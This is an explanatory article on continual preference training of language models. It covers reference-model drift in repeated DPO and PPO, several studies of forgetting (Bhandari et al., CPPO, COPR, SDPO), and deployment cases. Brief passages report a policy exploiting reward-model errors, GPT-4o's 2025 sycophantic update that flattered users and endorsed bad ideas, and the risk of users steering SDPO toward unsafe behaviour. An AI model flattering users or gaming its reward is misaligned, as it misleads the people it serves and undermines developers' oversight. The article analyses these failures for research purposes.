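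$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,(r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_t(x,y))/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $r_1$ to $r_t$ are the rewards in rounds 1 to $t$. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers and $\beta$ is 1. Round one gives answer A a reward of 1 and the others 0, and round two does the same for B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
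| After round one | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After round two, moved reference | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| After round two, original reference, new rewards only | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| After round two, original reference, both rewards added | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

With the moved reference, A keeps its advantage even though round two doesn't reward it. A developer who keeps the original reference has to supply the old rewards again, or the policy loses everything it learned in round one.

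Moving the reference after each round lets drift accumulate. If five rounds in a row reward A, its probability reaches 98.7%, the same as after a single round with a $\beta$ of 0.2. The KL divergence from the original model rises from 0.12 nats after the first round to 1.02 after the fifth. The penalty doesn't measure this total, because it compares each round's policy only with the previous round's. If the original model remained the reference, A would stay at 58% no matter how many times the same feedback was repeated.

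Moving the reference also preserves the effect of outdated feedback. Suppose users change their minds and round two gives A a reward of −1. The two rewards cancel, so A returns to 33%. Training on the new reward with the original reference would lower it to 16%.

### Why real training departs from this ideal

Training a real network on new prompts also changes its answers to old ones. The formula leaves this out because it treats every prompt separately. Under the formula, moving the reference would preserve round one perfectly if the two rounds used different prompts.

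The formula also doesn't depend on which weights training starts from. In practice, round two usually starts from round one's weights and ends after one or two passes through the data. Some of what the model learned in round one can therefore survive even if round two uses the original reference model and none of the old feedback.

DPO also departs from the ideal because its loss has no finite optimum when each pair has only one label. Moving the reference makes this worse by resetting every margin to zero. A pair with a margin of 3 relative to the original model has a weight of 0.05 in the update. After the reference moves, the same pair has a weight of 0.5, so DPO pushes its two answers apart ten times as hard. If a pair comes back in several rounds, the gap between its answers can keep widening.

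If the reference model in PPO is replaced with the policy from the previous round, the KL penalty no longer discourages mistakes learned in earlier rounds. For example, if the policy learned in round one to exploit an error in the reward model, the new reference model exploits the same error.

### Two rounds of DPO with different preferences

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, by Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, is the most direct test of repeated DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference and then on another, in both orders, with pairs from four public datasets:

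- **HH-RLHF.** The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs come from separate sets of conversations, with less than 1% of prompts in common.
- **HelpSteer2.** The two preferences are for more detailed and for more coherent answers.
- **PKU-SafeRLHF.** The preferences are again harmlessness and helpfulness, but many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn.
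- **UltraFeedback.** The preferences are for following instructions and for honesty.

In each round, the researchers trained for one pass over between 1,878 and 9,000 preference pairs, with a $\beta$ of 0.3. They kept training the same rank-32 adapter, changed the reference model to the checkpoint from the end of round one, and did not replay any old pairs.

Results were always measured against the original model. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which training widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in favour of the chosen one, so 50% means no overall change.

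| Dataset | Order of training | First preference, after round one | First preference, after round two | Second preference, after round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HH-RLHF | harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | detailed, then coherent | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherent, then detailed | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
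| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

The second round of training reduced accuracy on the first preference in five of the eight runs, but never back to 50%. The strong harmlessness preference in PKU-SafeRLHF persisted, and the two UltraFeedback preferences reinforced each other. Training on instructions alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

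### Conflict or forgetting

The losses on HH-RLHF look more like a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness than forgetting. When Bhandari and colleagues trained the original model on harmlessness first, its accuracy on helpfulness fell 11.9 points, from 50% to 38.1%. The same training lowered accuracy by a similar amount, 10.7 points, when the model had already learned helpfulness.

The formula for a moving reference allows a broader check. If the rewards from two rounds add up, the final margin for a preference should equal its margin after training on that preference alone plus its margin after training on the other one alone. The experiment covered both orders, so its results include all of these margins. The table gives average reward margins relative to the original model.

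| Preference | Trained on it alone | Trained on the other alone | Sum | Actual, trained first | Actual, trained last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2, detailed | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2, coherent | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
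| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The sum predicts every final margin to within 27%, and most of them much more closely. The order of training also makes little difference, as the final accuracies for the two orders differ by at most 3.8 points. If the second round mainly erased the first, a preference should do much better when it comes last.

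These are averages from single runs, and the experiment has no model trained on both preferences at once. If such a model also reached only about 55% on helpfulness, that would mean the two sets of pairs conflict, whereas a much higher score would mean the second round caused forgetting.

Average margins can also be misleading. In PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 9.9 points after harmlessness training, while the average margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23. The margin must have grown a lot on a minority of pairs and shrunk a little on many others. In HH-RLHF, margins fell most on the helpfulness pairs that the model had ranked most confidently before harmlessness training, and hardly changed on average for the quarter ranked least confidently. In UltraFeedback, the most confidently ranked pairs gained the most.

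### Perpendicular updates

Bhandari and colleagues also tested whether the second round pushes the weights directly against the first. During round two, they compared the gradients for the new and old preferences. A cosine similarity of −1 would mean that every update toward the new preference moves the weights directly away from the old one. The averages were between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. The researchers interpret the changes as a result of drift or of differences in the strength of the two preferences, and call this evidence suggestive.

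These numbers have no baseline. Gradients from small batches are mostly noise, so two batches for the *same* preference might also have a cosine close to zero, and −0.007 would then be less negligible than it looks. Even perpendicular updates can do damage. If round one has brought the old loss close to a minimum, its gradient is near zero, and moving the weights in almost any direction raises the loss.

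A second measurement compares the change in the adapter weights during round two with the whole adapter after round one, and again finds a cosine close to zero. This result is nearly uninformative because most of that adapter is the random initialization of matrix $A$. With the usual software settings, a new rank-32 adapter on this model's 224 matrices has an overall norm of about 48.9, and after round one the adapters' norms were between 48.8 and 49.4. A better test would compare the two rounds' changes with each other.

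The experiment can't show whether LoRA helped or hurt, because no run used full fine-tuning. It also scored existing answers instead of having the model write new ones, and it didn't test general abilities such as translation or arithmetic.

O-LoRA makes updates perpendicular on purpose. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*. For each new task, it freezes the earlier adapters and trains another one, with a penalty on the overlap between the new matrix $A_t$ and each earlier $A_i$:

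$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_{i<t} \lVert A_i A_t^\top \rVert^2$$

An adapter responds to the input directions given by the rows of $A$. If the penalty reaches zero, the new adapter produces no output for inputs that lie entirely along the older adapters' directions. A layer with 4,096 inputs has room for 512 perpendicular adapters of rank 8. The software can add them all together without identifying which task a request belongs to.

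This is a stricter condition than a cosine of zero between two whole adapters, which can occur even when both respond to the same inputs. But with O-LoRA, a new adapter still changes the answers to old prompts, because real inputs have components in many directions. The penalty also protects only the earlier adapters, not the abilities of the base model. Wang and colleagues tested O-LoRA on tasks such as text classification, and how well it works for preferences is still unknown.

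### CPPO: protecting the good answers

In PPO, both the policy and the reward model can forget. In *CPPO*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting in both. They split a dataset of Reddit posts into those about relationships and those on 28 other topics, and trained models to summarise first one group and then the other. After the second round of training, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the first group had fallen from 74.4% to 69.7%. With a penalty on changes to important weights, similar to EWC, it fell only to 72.0%.

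For the policy, their method CPPO (continual PPO) adds a penalty on changes in the probabilities of sampled answers:

$$a(y)\, L_{\text{PPO}} - b(y)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's clipped objective and $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy from the previous round. The weight $a$ controls how much the policy learns from an answer, and $b$ how strongly it holds on to the answer's old probability. CPPO sets both weights according to the answer's probability and reward:

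| Answer | Learning weight $a$ | Retention weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probable, high reward | higher | higher |
| Probable, low reward | higher | lower |
| Improbable, high reward | higher | lower |
| Improbable, low reward | lower | lower |
| Anything in between | unchanged | unchanged |

The policy therefore preserves only what it already does well, and it can still stop producing common bad answers and produce rare good ones more often. One version sets the weights with fixed formulas, while the other searches for new weights that fit the table for each batch.

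Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 policy and scored its summaries with a larger reward model that had learned from all the preferences.

| Method | First group, after round one | First group, change in round two | Both groups, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2.63 | −0.08 | 2.61 |
| PPO, retrained on all data | 2.63 | −0.06 | 2.67 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.83 | −0.04 | 2.80 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | +0.16 | 3.21 |

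Of these methods, only CPPO had a higher score on the first group after round two than after round one. But most of its final lead over PPO was already there after round one, when the model had no earlier round to forget. CPPO seems to train this small model more stably in general, so its effect on forgetting is hard to isolate.

The weighting matters. With a retention weight of 1 for every answer, the model scored only 2.48 after round one, and its score on the first group still fell by 0.05 in round two.

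The scoring model also seems to overrate CPPO. It gave human-written summaries only 2.90, but people who rated summaries of 100 posts gave the human-written ones 4.90, those from a larger CPPO model 4.73, and those from PPO 4.37. Because the experiment assumes that the old data is no longer available, the retention penalty covers only answers to new prompts. That may be enough when both rounds consist of Reddit summaries, but it offers less protection when the tasks differ.

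### COPR: fixed targets for old pairs

Several of the same researchers later tested more varied tasks. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *COPR*, start from the optimum for a moving reference. They give a trained model a specific target for how to divide its probability among the answers in a comparison:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,s(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{t-1}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\,s(y')/\beta}}$$

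The sum covers only the answers that raters compared. For a pair, the score $s$ is $c$ for the chosen answer and $-c$ for the rejected one. COPR draws $c$ at random between 0 and 1, with an average of one third. For example, if the previous policy gave both answers the same probability, then with $\beta = 1$ and $c = 1/3$ the chosen answer should get 66% of their combined probability. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the policy's actual shares and the logarithms of these target shares, so COPR, like IPO, has a finite goal.

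This matters most for replay. COPR stores 5% of the old examples with their original targets, which don't change in later rounds. If DPO updated its reference model between rounds, replaying an old pair would reset its margin and push its answers further apart. When the error on an earlier task's examples rises above its level at the start of the round, COPR increases their weight in the loss until the error comes back down.

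In the main experiment, Llama-7B learned to answer questions helpfully and harmlessly, then to summarise Reddit posts, and then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A different automatic judge scored each task on a scale from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the average drop from a task's earlier score.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Reviews | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one task after another | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.043 |
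| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.024 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.019 |
| Reinforcement learning, retrained on all data | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | not reported |

COPR performed almost as well as full retraining while keeping only 5% of the old data, but it beat DPO with replay by only 0.02 on average. CPPO did worse than DPO with replay, which the researchers attribute to its reward model having to keep learning new kinds of task.

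Using old examples mattered more than the exact loss. Removing COPR's constraints on old examples lowered its average score from 0.778 to 0.712 and raised forgetting to 0.056. Replacing the constraints with ordinary replay gave an average of 0.752 and forgetting of 0.025. The experiment didn't include DPO without replay, so it doesn't show how much replay contributed to DPO's results.

COPR's answers also stayed more varied. The share of distinct word pairs in its text was 0.66, compared with 0.42 for DPO with replay and 0.69 for human writing. Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the unlimited gap between chosen and rejected answers.

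In an earlier version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), which used a slightly different loss and score, however, COPR forgot more than DPO with replay (0.029 against 0.024), although its average score was higher. In the same version, forgetting fell from 0.041 with 1% of the old examples replayed to 0.019 with 10%. The order of the tasks mattered about as much, with forgetting between 0.027 and 0.049 in the four orders tested.

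### Learning from the user's next message

These methods all need someone to compare answers. Users rarely do that, but they often react in their next message, for example by pointing out a mistake or asking for a shorter version. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trains models directly on these reactions, using self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO).

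Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only one word. The software runs the same model over its answer a second time, now with the complaint added to the prompt. The model can see what went wrong, so it assigns different probabilities to the words it wrote. The difference serves as the advantage of each token:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

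Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave token $t$ when it wrote the answer, and $q_t$ is the token's probability when the prompt also includes the user's next message. If the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.1 with the complaint in the prompt, its advantage is −1.8, and the update makes it less probable. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the two probabilities are almost the same, so the update changes little. SDPO doesn't need a rater, a reward model or a second answer.

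The researchers first trained on about 14,000 recorded conversations with older OpenAI models, selected because users had reacted to the answers. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. Ordinary SFT on the recorded answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9% and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1% to 51.2%, partly because the older models' answers were often poor.

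A second experiment is closer to repeated updating. Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each, and the earlier preferences remained strong as it learned the later ones. In another test, a simulated user's preference switched from short, casual answers to the opposite after 250 interactions, and Qwen3-4B soon reversed its behaviour. The method can therefore keep old preferences that are compatible with new ones and drop those that are not.

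Kleine Buening and colleagues tested SDPO under favourable conditions, however. The three preferences they chose don't conflict, and language models played the users and judged the results. SDPO also has no fixed reference model. The target for each update is the current model with the user's message added to its context, so the target changes with the policy, and nothing in the loss pulls the policy back after thousands of interactions. The researchers warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because SDPO doesn't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation.

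### Updates to deployed models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of repeated updates at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked to the latest model and compared its answers, and about once a week the developers trained new preference models and policies on the old and new comparisons together. The goal stayed the same, and full retraining avoided most of the risk of forgetting earlier feedback, so the paper can't show how much a model would have forgotten without the old data.

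Bai and colleagues, whose project produced the HH-RLHF dataset, found that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict, but that a preference model trained on a mixture of both could learn when each should take priority. This helps explain the HH-RLHF results. It supports the view that the losses in repeated DPO came partly from this conflict, and suggests that joint training could reduce them.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of forgetting. Meta's researchers improved their chat model in several rounds, at first training each version only on the best answers from the previous one. The third version was better overall but worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. This looks like the loss of an ability, since nobody had set out to discourage rhymes, though the evidence is the researchers' own reading and not a test score. In later rounds they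 added the best answers from all earlier versions, a form of replay, and they report that this solved the problem.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o went wrong for a different reason. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but the checks before release included no specific test for flattery.

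This problem comes mainly from a changed objective. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers highly, so a model trained on their ratings can become more flattering without forgetting anything. Replaying old examples might have softened the effect, but the new reward would still have favored flattery. The useful remedies were to restore the earlier version, reconsider the reward, and test for flattery before the next release.

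Some products now update far more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions and has the data for the next training step within about two hours. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, -0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Because this reward trains the model to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject, the drop in suggestions isn't a sign of forgetting. To find out whether the model has lost any coding ability, Cursor would have to test the old and new versions on the same tasks, including edits that the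 new version rarely suggests.
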